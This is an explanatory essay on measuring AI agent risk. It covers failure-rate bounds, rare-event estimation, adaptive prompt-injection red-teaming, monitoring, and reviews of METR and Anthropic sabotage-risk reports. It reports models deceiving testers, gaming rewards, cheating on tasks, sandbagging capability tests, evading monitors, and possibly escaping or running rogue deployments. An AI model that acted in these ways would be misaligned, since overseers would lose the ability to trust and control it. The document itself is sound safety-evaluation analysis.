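Tests of what a model tends to do can lead its developer to withhold it. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

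That same month, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards despite its "Critical" hacking ability, but it held the next model back because of that model's bad tendencies. The company was already worried about such behaviour. In mid-September, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* that OpenAI doubted that the industry could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

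Stopping a release takes less evidence than approving one. If a model repeatedly deceives testers, the developer doesn't need to know whether the rate in real use would be 1% or 5% to decide that the model needs more work. Hsu and Arnesen's results leave open the possibility that tests made GPT-6.1 look worse than it would have been in use. But OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so even a mistaken decision to stop the release would have caused a fairly short delay.

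Meta used a different standard for its coding model, comparing it with other open models. In a preliminary test, the model showed unwanted tendencies about as often as most of them, though gpt-oss-120b did substantially better. Meta released the weights, mainly because the model added no serious hacking or weapons risk to what was already available. Such a comparison shows whether a release makes things worse, but not whether the model's tendencies are acceptable for a particular job.

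### When to rely on a measured tendency

The refund shop can reasonably act on its estimate of two wrong refunds a day if these conditions hold:

- The agent in the test is the agent that customers will meet, with the same model version, instructions, tools and memory.
- The shop has evidence for its weights, especially for the share of customers who will try the tricks that work best.
- Somebody has checked a sample of the runs that the grader passed, and compared what the agent did with what it said it did.
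- The failure rate stays about the same when the shop adds or removes signs of a test, or tells the agent what the test is for. If the rate moves between 0.2% and 1%, the shop should plan for 1%.
- Results from replayed cases and a small live trial roughly agree with those from invented cases.
- The shop can afford to be wrong. If the true rate is ten times the estimate, 20 wrong refunds a day cost up to $4,000. That is four times the average loss the owner wanted to allow, but still within the $10,000 cap.

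## Rare failures, sample sizes and red-teaming

Suppose the refund agent handles 3,000 test cases without paying a wrong refund. Its failure rate could still be too high to meet the shop's claim of fewer than 1 wrong refund in 4,000 cases. An agent that fails in 1 case in 3,000 would make no errors in such a test about 37% of the time.

### The ceiling after a clean test

If the agent's true failure rate is p, it handles one case correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent cases in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean run has only a 5% chance:

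(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When n is large, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 clean cases, the ceiling is 0.1%. At 20,000 cases a day, that means up to 20 wrong refunds a day, which would cost $4,000.

| Clean cases | Ceiling on the failure rate | Wrong refunds a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 200 | $40,000 without the cap |
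| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 | $4,000 |
| 12,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 5 | $1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | $40 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.0002 | 4 cents |

The shop would need 41 years to see 300 million cases. It does not need a failure rate as low as 1 in 100 million, but a service that answers a billion questions a day would still fail ten times a day at that rate.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the ceiling, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this particular agent has a 95% chance of being below the ceiling. Some researchers use a stricter, two-sided version. The formula in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026), for example, works out to about 3.7/n at the same confidence level.

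Good agents will also often fail a test that allows no failures in 12,000 cases. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, as the shop estimated from its tendency tests, the agent has only a 30% chance of passing. One failure in n cases raises the ceiling on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The shop could instead run about 47,400 cases and accept up to six failures, which supports the same claim and gives that agent about an 80% chance of passing. It has to choose the number of cases and allowed failures beforehand, because the stated confidence no longer holds if it adds cases until the result looks good.

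### What the formula assumes

The formula works only if the grader recognises every failure. If the grader catches half of the wrong refunds, the ceiling after 3,000 cases with no detected failures doubles to 0.2%, or $8,000 a day. If the grader can't recognise forged receipts, the test sets no ceiling on refunds paid against them.

The test cases also have to be a random sample of the cases the agent will meet in use, and the agent has to behave as it would with real customers, which it may not do if it can tell it is being tested. OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations comes fairly close to such a sample. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and aimed to detect any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in at least 0.003% of conversations, which is also the upper limit on the failure rate that 100,000 cases without a failure would give. Most of its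 forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. But for GPT-5.4 it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, and the real figure was 35.2.

That 21-fold error seems to have come mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, which a confidence bound doesn't cover because it allows only for sampling error. If the shop's estimate of two wrong refunds a day were too low by the same factor, it would pay 42 wrong refunds and lose $8,400 a day.

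Finally, the cases have to be independent. Suppose the shop writes 300 situations and runs each one ten times. If the agent always does the same thing in the same situation, the shop has 300 tests rather than 3,000, and the ceiling is 1% rather than 0.1%. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) repeats prompts this way to find failures that a single run would miss, but cautions that the uncertainty estimates may be too optimistic if the answers are correlated.

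There is good evidence that a model's failures cluster. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, gave three models many versions of the same school mathematics problems, changing only the names and numbers. On one problem, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, came from versions that contained the fraction 2/7. Taking a majority vote over several runs concentrated the failures further, because voting removes random slips but keeps the errors that most runs share.

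All copies of the refund agent have the same weights, so a story that fools one copy will probably fool the others. An average of 1 wrong refund in 4,000 cases could mean five every day, or none for 99 days and then 500 on the hundredth, when a trick spreads among fraudsters. Without the cap, those 500 refunds would cost $100,000 in a day. For the same reason, a second copy of the model is a weak check on the first. If each copy wrongly accepts 1 claim in 1,000, both will wrongly accept only 1 in a million if they fail independently, but still 1 in 1,000 if the same claims fool both.

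### Why testing could not certify aircraft software

Engineers met these problems long before language models existed. Software that controls an aircraft was supposed to have a chance of failure between one in 10 million and one in a billion on a flight of one to ten hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to show this by testing. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours runs for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it fails. Engineers would wait about 114,000 years for the first failure with ten copies running at once, and about 114 years with 10,000 copies.

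Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two shortcuts, one of which is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement so far. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when the researchers Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Engineers can't simply measure how often highly reliable versions fail together, because these joint failures are as rare as the system failures, and the shortcut was meant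 to avoid waiting for those.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that separately written versions of a program fail together because some inputs are difficult for everyone. They also work out what to expect from a system that has never failed. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, a system that has run for time t without failing has a t/(t + s) chance of running for a further time s without failing. It therefore has a 50% chance of lasting as long again. By this formula, a refund agent that has handled 3,000 test cases without error has a 3,000/23,000 chance, or 13%, of getting through its first full day of 20,000 cases without a wrong refund.

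Other evidence can justify more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini found that it usually adds less than people hope. For example, if a development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects, its chance of succeeding in the next is about 11 in 12. They also warned that fixing one fault can introduce another. If the refund agent fails on case 9,000 and the shop rewrites the agent's instructions, the earlier 8,999 cases tested a different agent, so the count has to start again.

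Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their 1993 paper never proposed a fixed limit on what testing can show, though people have often cited it for one, such as 1 failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on how many tests people can run, and cheaper computing has raised that number a great deal. As the number of tests grows, the remaining doubt shifts to whether the test set-up is realistic and whether it detects failures. That seems even truer of an AI agent, since nobody has a complete written definition of, for example, a wrong refund.

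### Getting more from fewer tests

The shop can run far fewer tests if only false claims can lead to wrong refunds. It expects about 400 false claims among its 20,000 daily cases, so keeping wrong refunds below five a day requires a failure rate below 5/400, or 1.25%, on those claims. Showing that would take about 240 tests without a failure on randomly chosen false claims, compared with 12,000 on cases of every kind. But this depends on the estimate of 400. If fraudsters send 1,000 false claims a day, the same test result wouldn't rule out 12 or 13 wrong refunds a day.

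Researchers have developed more elaborate methods, and most of them also concentrate on likely failures and then correct for having done so.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to forecast how likely the worst query in a much larger set is to get a harmful answer. A query that gets a safe answer once may still get a harmful one in 1 run out of 1,000. They estimate this probability for each test query and extrapolate from the ten highest. The extrapolation uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. In their version, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor.

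Suppose the most successful of 100 false claims gets a refund in 1 run in 1,000 (10^−3), and the most successful of 1,000 claims gets a refund in 1 run in 100 (10^−2). The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in claims, the best of 10,000 will succeed about 5% of the time (10^−1.33), and the best of 100,000 about 13% of the time (10^−0.89).

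Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the figure for a set of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third of all forecasts were too low. The method assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones, so it doesn't cover fraudsters who learn from each refusal.

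Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first show that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They gave the open model Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. It answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each using its most likely words, but it answered 74% harmfully at least once when it gave 10,000 varied answers to each.

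To avoid running every request 10,000 times, researchers use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Suppose an altered refund agent paid a certain false claim in half of its runs, and the original agent was 5,000 times less likely to produce each of those runs. The original's failure rate on that claim would be 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

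The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. The estimates are correct on average, but a single estimate can be far too low if the altered model rarely fails in the way the original would. The tester also needs access to the model's internals, which a shop that rents its model doesn't have. An estimate for one request may be a poor guide to the next, because harmless rewording sometimes changed the probability by several powers of ten. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) works out error ranges for a related method, though only on a tiny model that writes children's stories.

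Failures cluster around certain names and numbers in a problem, and Kim and colleagues used this to reduce the number of tests needed. Their program starts with random versions of the problem, records which names and numbers led to failures, and picks those more often in the next round. It then corrects for the uneven sampling. In the best case, random sampling needed 156 times as many runs for the same precision. The method could also distinguish models that look equally good on ordinary tests, such as two with more than 99.9% accuracy on the same problem, whose failure rates were 0.025% and 0.061%. Most of the failure rates measured were roughly between 0.01% and 0.1%, higher than the 0.001% that corresponds to "five nines" (99.999%) accuracy. The study left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to analyse, and a safety case would most need help with those.

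Multilevel estimation works out the rate of a rare failure in stages. Suppose the shop can score how close each reply comes to a wrong refund. It runs 200 random cases and keeps the worst 10%. It makes small changes to those 20 cases until it has 200 that are all at least as bad as the mildest of the 20, keeps the worst 10% again, and so on. If it has kept the worst 10% three times and 20 of the latest 200 cases end in a wrong refund, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000.

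*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to their internals. Some estimates took only 200 evaluations. The failures were extremely long or repetitive answers, whose severity is easy to score, and the prompts were artificial combinations of word fragments. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as a way to compare models rather than as rates to expect in use.

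Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated much smaller probabilities, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, but only for very small models producing one particular token. Some earlier methods often estimated zero for the rarest tokens, while another tended to overestimate. Their multilevel method was less biased, but they suggest that the method that overestimates may suit a safety audit better, since an underestimate can hide a danger.

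Nazeri and colleagues prove a minimum probability of harm. A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability, so its possible answers form a tree. The researchers search the tree for harmful answers and add up their probabilities. The sum can't exceed the true probability of harm, because unexplored branches can only add to the total. For one dangerous request to the small model Llama 3.2 3B, they proved that the probability was at least 6 in 10 million. Random sampling with the same amount of computing found no harmful answers and gave a ceiling of about 5%, which is about 80,000 times higher. The true rate could be almost anywhere between the two. The proof also assumes that the test for harm is correct, and in these experiments the test was a short list of forbidden words.

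| Method | What it gives | Is the result guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Random tests | A ceiling on the average failure rate | Yes, at the stated confidence, if the assumptions hold |
| Forecasting (Jones and colleagues) | The worst query in a larger set | No |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | The failure rate for one query | No, though it is correct on average |
| Learned sampling (Kim and colleagues) | The average rate over a known set of problems | No, but it comes with an error range |
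| Multilevel estimation (Eshra and colleagues) | The rate over artificial prompts | No |
| Tree search (Nazeri and colleagues) | A floor for one prompt | Yes, but a floor can only show that a model is unsafe |

To state an upper limit on wrong refunds, the shop should still run random tests, either on all kinds of cases or on false claims alone. The other methods can help it choose between models and find situations that need more testing.

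### Red-teaming as a search

Red-teamers look for failures wherever they think they can find them, rather than sampling ordinary use. If one of them gets the agent to pay a false claim, the shop knows that the failure exists. It can then run the same trick 100 times, and if 60 runs succeed, it knows that the trick works roughly 60% of the time. It still can't estimate the number of wrong refunds a day, because it doesn't know how many fraudsters will discover the trick.

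If the red team makes 3,000 attempts and they all fail, the shop can't use the 3/n formula to claim a ceiling of 0.1%, because the red team chose its attempts, often building one on another, so they aren't a random sample. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can mislead in both directions, since it can turn up failures too rare to matter in practice and miss others by looking in the wrong place.

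A search that finds no successful attack can be useful evidence, but its value depends on how hard the testers tried and whether they could learn from failed attacks. Many published defences were tested only against a fixed list of attacks. An adaptive tester changes the attack based on how the defence responds.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin et al., 2025) reports the clearest results, from attacks on 12 defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions. The attacks used both automated search and human testers. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

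*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap on a small open model. Several defences that let through few of the fixed attacks let through up to 50% of the adaptive ones. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the adaptive attacks covered only 40 cases, which the paper calls a vulnerable subset, while the fixed attacks covered 420. The paper classes the attacks built into AgentDojo as fixed, so the low attack success rates against Progent and FORGE on that benchmark don't show how well they would resist a persistent attacker, although the rules they enforce in ordinary software would still apply.

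The type of defence matters too. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with an automated attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. It reports that every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with their default safety settings, all leaked every secret the testers had planted. The only defence that didn't fail was ordinary code that checked each reply before sending it, which leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

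Those 15,000 attacks don't establish a ceiling of 3/15,000 for the filter, for the same reason that the red team's 3,000 attempts don't. A better reason to trust the filter is that it works outside the model, as the refund cap does. Its task was also fairly easy, since the operator knows what the secrets are.

These experiments used older models, and the latest ones may resist longer. But the results are a strong reason to discount any claim that a defence works when the only evidence is tests against a fixed list of attacks.

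### What a red-team report has to state

"Experts tested the agent and found no serious problems" is almost worthless as evidence, because a reader can't tell whether the experts spent an afternoon or a year. A useful report states at least the following:

- Time: how many people worked for how many hours, how much computing they used, and how long they took to find each success.
- Skill: what the testers had done before. People who know payment fraud will try different things from people who know language models.
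- Access: whether the testers could read the agent's instructions, see its reasoning, inspect the defences, open many accounts and try again after a refusal.
- Method: whether they adapted their attacks, how many attempts they made, which kinds of attack they left out and why they stopped.
- Target and result: the exact version of the agent, what counted as a success, and every success, including those the shop later fixed.

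The reader can then compare the testers with the attackers the shop expects. If a gang pays three skilled people $30,000 for a month's work and they find a reliable trick, the gang can recover that money in three days, even with the $10,000 daily cap. A month's work by three experienced testers with full access would therefore imitate the threat reasonably well, whereas two afternoons of red-teaming do so poorly.

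Time to the first success is also worth tracking across versions. If testers needed two hours to fool the old agent and 40 hours to fool the new one, the shop has some evidence that fraud has become harder, but still no failure rate. In the second test, the testers have to search for new tricks. If the shop fixes the tricks in the first report and the testers only retry those, they are using a fixed list, the kind of test that most of the 12 defences had passed.

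## Combining the two kinds of evidence

The refund shop has a cap that should hold its losses to $10,000 a day, and a clean test of 3,000 cases that puts a ceiling on how often the agent pays wrongly. One formula combines them into an upper limit on the average daily loss:

expected loss ≤ (1 − q) × min(B, n × p × s) + q × M

- q is the chance that the cap fails on a given day.
- B is the most the shop can lose in a day while the cap works, $10,000.
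- n is the number of cases a day, 20,000.
- p is the share of cases that end in a wrong refund, and s is the loss from each one, $200.
- M is the most the shop can lose in a day without the cap, $4 million.

The part before the plus sign covers days when the cap works. The loss on such a day can't exceed B, and on average it can't exceed n × p × s, so the shop can use whichever is smaller. The part after the plus sign covers days when the cap fails, and assumes the agent then pays the maximum in every case.

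After 3,000 clean cases, the ceiling on p is 0.001. That allows an average of 20 wrong refunds a day, which cost $4,000 and stay below the cap. If the cap fails on one day in 100,000 (q = 0.00001), the failures add an average of $40 a day, for a total of about $4,040. If it fails on one day in 1,000, they add $4,000, for a total of about $8,000.

| Test evidence | Expected daily loss if q = 0.00001 | Expected daily loss if q = 0.001 |
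|---|---|---|
| 12,000 clean cases | $1,040 | $5,000 |
| 3,000 clean cases | $4,040 | $8,000 |
| None that the shop can trust | $10,040 | $14,000 |

In this shop, M is n × s, so as long as n × p × s is below the cap, the formula comes to roughly $4 million × (p + q). The failure rate (p) and the chance of a broken cap (q) therefore matter equally, and the shop should work on whichever is larger. With q at 0.001, further testing could not bring the total below $4,000.

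The formula overstates the loss when failures come in clusters. Suppose the agent pays no wrong refunds for nine days and 200 on the tenth. The average is still 20 a day, or $4,000, but the cap limits the tenth day's loss to $10,000, so the actual average loss is $1,000 a day.

Other simplifications can make the total too low. Because p is a 95% ceiling, the total is no more certain than the test behind it. M is right only if the separate $200 limit on each refund still holds when the cap fails. If both rules run on the same payment server, an attacker who switches off one might also switch off the other, which would raise M to the full balance of the shop's account. With $20 million in the account and q at 0.001, the cap's failures would add $20,000 a day instead of $4,000.

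For an ordinary breakdown, though, M is far too high. If the server stops counting overnight and nobody is attacking, the agent still pays about 20 wrong refunds, and the shop loses $4,000 rather than $4 million. Breakdowns and attacks are therefore worth estimating separately. If nine in ten failures of the cap were ordinary breakdowns, a q of 0.001 would add only about $400 a day.

An average also doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from rare large ones. At q = 0.001, the chance that the cap fails at least once in 90 days is 1 − 0.999^90, or about 9%. The shop's owner can absorb a $10,000 loss on a bad day, but probably couldn't accept a 9% chance of a day that might cost $4 million. So the shop should tell the owner how likely a disaster is, as well as the expected loss.

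### Why the cap depends on the model

A capable model may be able to make one of the bound's assumptions false, for example by breaking into the payment server. If we ignore breakdowns, q is therefore the chance that the agent tries to get around the cap, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. If the agent has a 1% chance of trying on a given day and a 10% chance of succeeding, q is 0.001.

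Tests of the agent's tendencies and hacking ability help to estimate how often it will try to get past the cap and how often it will succeed. Both kinds of test therefore help to show how reliable the bound is, as well as providing separate evidence. If the shop switches to a model that would succeed half the time, q rises to 0.005 and the expected loss rises to about $24,000 a day, even though the cap hasn't changed and the new model might do better on the refund tests.

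The 1% daily chance is hard to establish. At 20,000 cases a day, it means that the agent presses in about 1 case in 2 million, and the shop would need roughly 6 million clean tests to show a rate that low. Its 3,000 clean tests are consistent with up to 20 attempts a day. The rate also depends on the work, since the agents' illicit cooperation in the Hugging Face incident centred on tasks that no model had solved. For a busy agent, it seems safer to assume that some copy will eventually press, and to put the effort into isolation and proofs that make success unlikely.

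One flaw in the tests can make several parts of the formula wrong at once. A model that recognises tests might behave well when testers measure its tendencies and do badly on purpose when they measure its hacking ability. If the true chances were 5% and 50%, q would be 0.025 rather than 0.001, and the expected loss would be about $104,000 a day. The measured p would probably be too low as well.

### Handing over to a simpler system

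Engineers who can't verify a complex controller sometimes pair it with a simple one that they can verify. This is called run-time assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex design. The complex controller, perhaps a neural network that drives a vehicle, operates in normal conditions. A monitor checks the vehicle's state many times a second and switches control to the simple controller, which might only be able to brake, before it is too late for braking to help. Engineers then need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the simple controller.

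The handover has to come early enough for the vehicle to stop. A vehicle that travels at a steady 20 metres a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the vehicle may cover another 2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to act when an obstacle is still 42 metres away. The vehicle will then stop before hitting a stationary obstacle, whatever mistake the neural network makes, provided that the sensors and brakes work.

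This design can be used for an AI agent when a safe state is always within reach and the monitor can recognise trouble before the agent does something irreversible. For refunds, the safe state is to stop paying and send cases to employees. The payment server could switch to it whenever the refunds in any ten minutes would exceed $1,000. The daily cap of $10,000 averages about $70 every ten minutes, so honest customers should rarely trigger the switch, except perhaps after a sale. A hijacked agent that paid $200 in every case would lose the shop $1,000 rather than $10,000. A patient fraudster could stay under the threshold, so the shop would still need the daily cap.

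The design is a poor fit for much of an agent's other work. Braking distance can be calculated from physics, but no equation gives the point at which a conversation with a fraudster becomes unrecoverable. Stopping can also be harmful. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave both copies unusable, so somebody has to design the fallback along with the task.

Zabolotnii extends the idea to agents with a set of mandatory checks. If any check fails or gives no answer, the agent has to retry, switch to another component, ask a person, wait or stop, and good results elsewhere can't make up for it. In one of his examples, an agent prepares a medication order from an out-of-date list. The agent has to refresh the list and then get a clinician's approval. If no clinician is free before the deadline, the order waits, and the system never approves it automatically. (A patient who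 urgently needs the drug may suffer from the wait, so even "do nothing" isn't always a safe state.)

He tested the checks on a coding agent that proposes changes to files. A language model that had not seen the checks wrote 124 test cases, which included 79 changes with a planted fault. The checks let through 35 of those 79 changes (44%). A rule that combined the same signals into one score let through the same number, because neither had a detector for those faults. If the refund shop's monitor missed 44% of fast attacks, an attack would cost about $5,000 on average, halfway between the cost with no monitor and the cost with a perfect one.

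### METR's assessment of four companies

No AI developer has published a formula like the shop's for its most serious risks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) combines the same kinds of evidence by judgment. METR asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write before they act, and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR assessed whole companies rather than single models so that it could repeat the assessment periodically instead of waiting for a model release.

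METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, which correspond roughly to capability, tendency, and access together with its limits. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings:

- Means: METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. Agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.
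- Motive: On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents took egregious actions to gain long-term power. It relied on real incidents, cheating in its own tests and information about training, and gave little weight to benchmarks of propensity.
- Opportunity: The companies' monitors caught many harmful actions, but their quality varied. A METR researcher who played the part of a misbehaving model inside Anthropic got past the existing monitors with modest effort. However, monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately, and the best models still needed to write out their reasoning on hard problems.

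METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

The reassuring half of this conclusion depends mostly on what the agents were unable to do, and much less on firm limits. According to the law firm Akerman, METR saw none of the four companies impose strict, universal limits on agents' permissions or require human review of their work. In a related METR survey, about 40% of people who work with the most advanced agents said they let the agents run any command for low-stakes work. An argument based on inability weakens as models improve. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and the Hugging Face incident followed in July.

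The companies could not veto the report, which was an improvement on METR's earlier arrangements. But any of them could have withdrawn quietly before approving the use of its information, and all could remove non-public details. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. These concessions probably matter more for comparisons between companies, which METR avoided, than for the overall conclusion, which was still unflattering.

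### How Anthropic weighs limits and tendencies

Anthropic began with a pilot report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes a six-month analysis that drew on hundreds of people. The usual approach, which treats capability, alignment and control as separate pillars of a safety case, proved inadequate for a real model. Current models could already do "a lot of quite scary things" if they were not monitored.

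Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, makes a combined argument about a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It covers eight pathways by which sabotage could prepare the way for a catastrophe, and rates how much reassurance comes from the model's tendencies and how much from monitoring and related safeguards:

| Pathway | Harmful actions needed | Reassurance from tendencies | Reassurance from safeguards |
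|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor work on safety research | Many, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hidden flaws in code that help future models | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoned training data for future models | Some, fairly complex | Strong | Moderate |
| Escape and independent operation | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
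| Long-running rogue deployment inside Anthropic | Some, complex | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotage of research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Sabotage of decisions in major governments | Many, fairly complex | Strong | Weak |

The safeguards rate lower than the tendencies on four pathways and never rate higher. Anthropic's case therefore rests mainly on an estimate of what the system tends to do, supported by limits on the harm it could do.

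Misbehaviour is easier to notice when it takes many actions. Anthropic's automatic monitor read at least 10% of the prompts that most employees sent to its coding agent. If a plan needed one harmful action, a monitor that samples 10% at random would have a 10% chance of reading it. With 50 harmful actions, the chance of reading at least one would be 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. But reading an action helps only if the monitor recognises it as harmful. Deliberately poor research looks like ordinary mistakes, which helps to explain why Anthropic rates its safeguards as weak against that pathway even though it requires many actions.

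Anthropic also states that its findings on capability, tendencies and safeguards all matter for most pathways, and that a large change in any of them could raise the risk substantially. The model's limited capability gives Anthropic confidence that a simple monitor will suffice and that the model could not have hidden bad tendencies from its testers. The refund shop's q involves the same dependence on a much smaller scale. Overall, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions to be "very low but not negligible".

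METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined a nearly identical version of the argument in March. METR agreed with the conclusion but disputed two of the main points supporting it.

METR concluded that Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6's tendencies was not sensitive enough to give strong reassurance. The assessment relied heavily on artificial scenarios, and METR thought the model might recognise them. METR had also seen misbehaviour that the assessment missed. On one set of long software tasks, the model cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR concluded that the assessment's lack of sensitivity weakened the case on the three pathways where Anthropic had rated the reassurance from tendencies as strong: deliberately poor research, poisoned training data and sabotage in governments.

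The other dispute was about the upper limit on what the model could do. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. In their final answers, none thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them. Doubt about this limit also affects the rest of the case, because Anthropic used the limit to argue that simple monitoring was enough.

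METR agreed with the verdict, and was more confident in it because the model had by then been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It recommended that Anthropic extend monitoring from 10% of use to nearly all of it. METR saw an unredacted version of the argument and had more than two dozen questions answered, but Anthropic could have vetoed its review.

A separate part of the February report argued that the risk from models automating research was also very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

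In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) updated the sabotage argument for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Three days after publication, Anthropic revised the report to clarify that red-teamers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. A reader of the earlier version could easily have set q too low.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", which it attributes to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to the blogger thezvi, the August report treats risk as the product of the probability of a form of misalignment, the harm it would cause, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. He accepts the arithmetic but doubts that anyone can measure the factors.

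They also depend on one another. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which would let them work against oversight without leaving evidence. If this were false, hidden misalignment would be more likely and safeguards would prevent less of the harm, and the product would rise for both reasons. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would then fail. thezvi questions whether the company would notice a problem, because one of its evaluations gave models unintended internet access 141,006 times and Anthropic found out only when it searched old records after OpenAI's incident.

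A limit can also fail even if a model does nothing to cause it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports another disclosure from August, that filters meant to stop models from helping build biological weapons had not run on those chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The February report, published during that period, had listed such filters among Anthropic's protections. For those chats, the chance that the limit failed was 100%, and safety depended on the contractors' intentions and the model's refusals.

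After its spring reviews, METR reviewed two sections of the August report, in October and November. METR's *Updates* (2026) also lists a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which staff from METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses.

### Confidence in the argument itself

Anthropic's verdicts are words such as "low", while the shop's formula gives a number. The number is more useful only if the argument behind it is sound. Barrett and colleagues use a weather forecast to show how a prediction differs from confidence in its source. A forecaster predicts sunshine for tomorrow, and past forecasts of sunshine have been right 19 times out of 20. That record gives 95% confidence in the forecaster, which is separate from the prediction itself. A developer can often gain confidence by claiming less. For example, it is very hard to support the claim that a system poses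 no cyber risk, but it may be possible to support a claim that losses above a stated amount have at most a stated probability.

The researchers got their figure of 70% for a seven-part argument by multiplying the confidence in each part. They also used a method that adds up the doubts. If each part has a 5% chance of being wrong, the total doubt is at most 35%, so confidence is at least 65%. That holds even if the same flaw affects several parts, so this method is safer for a case like Anthropic's.

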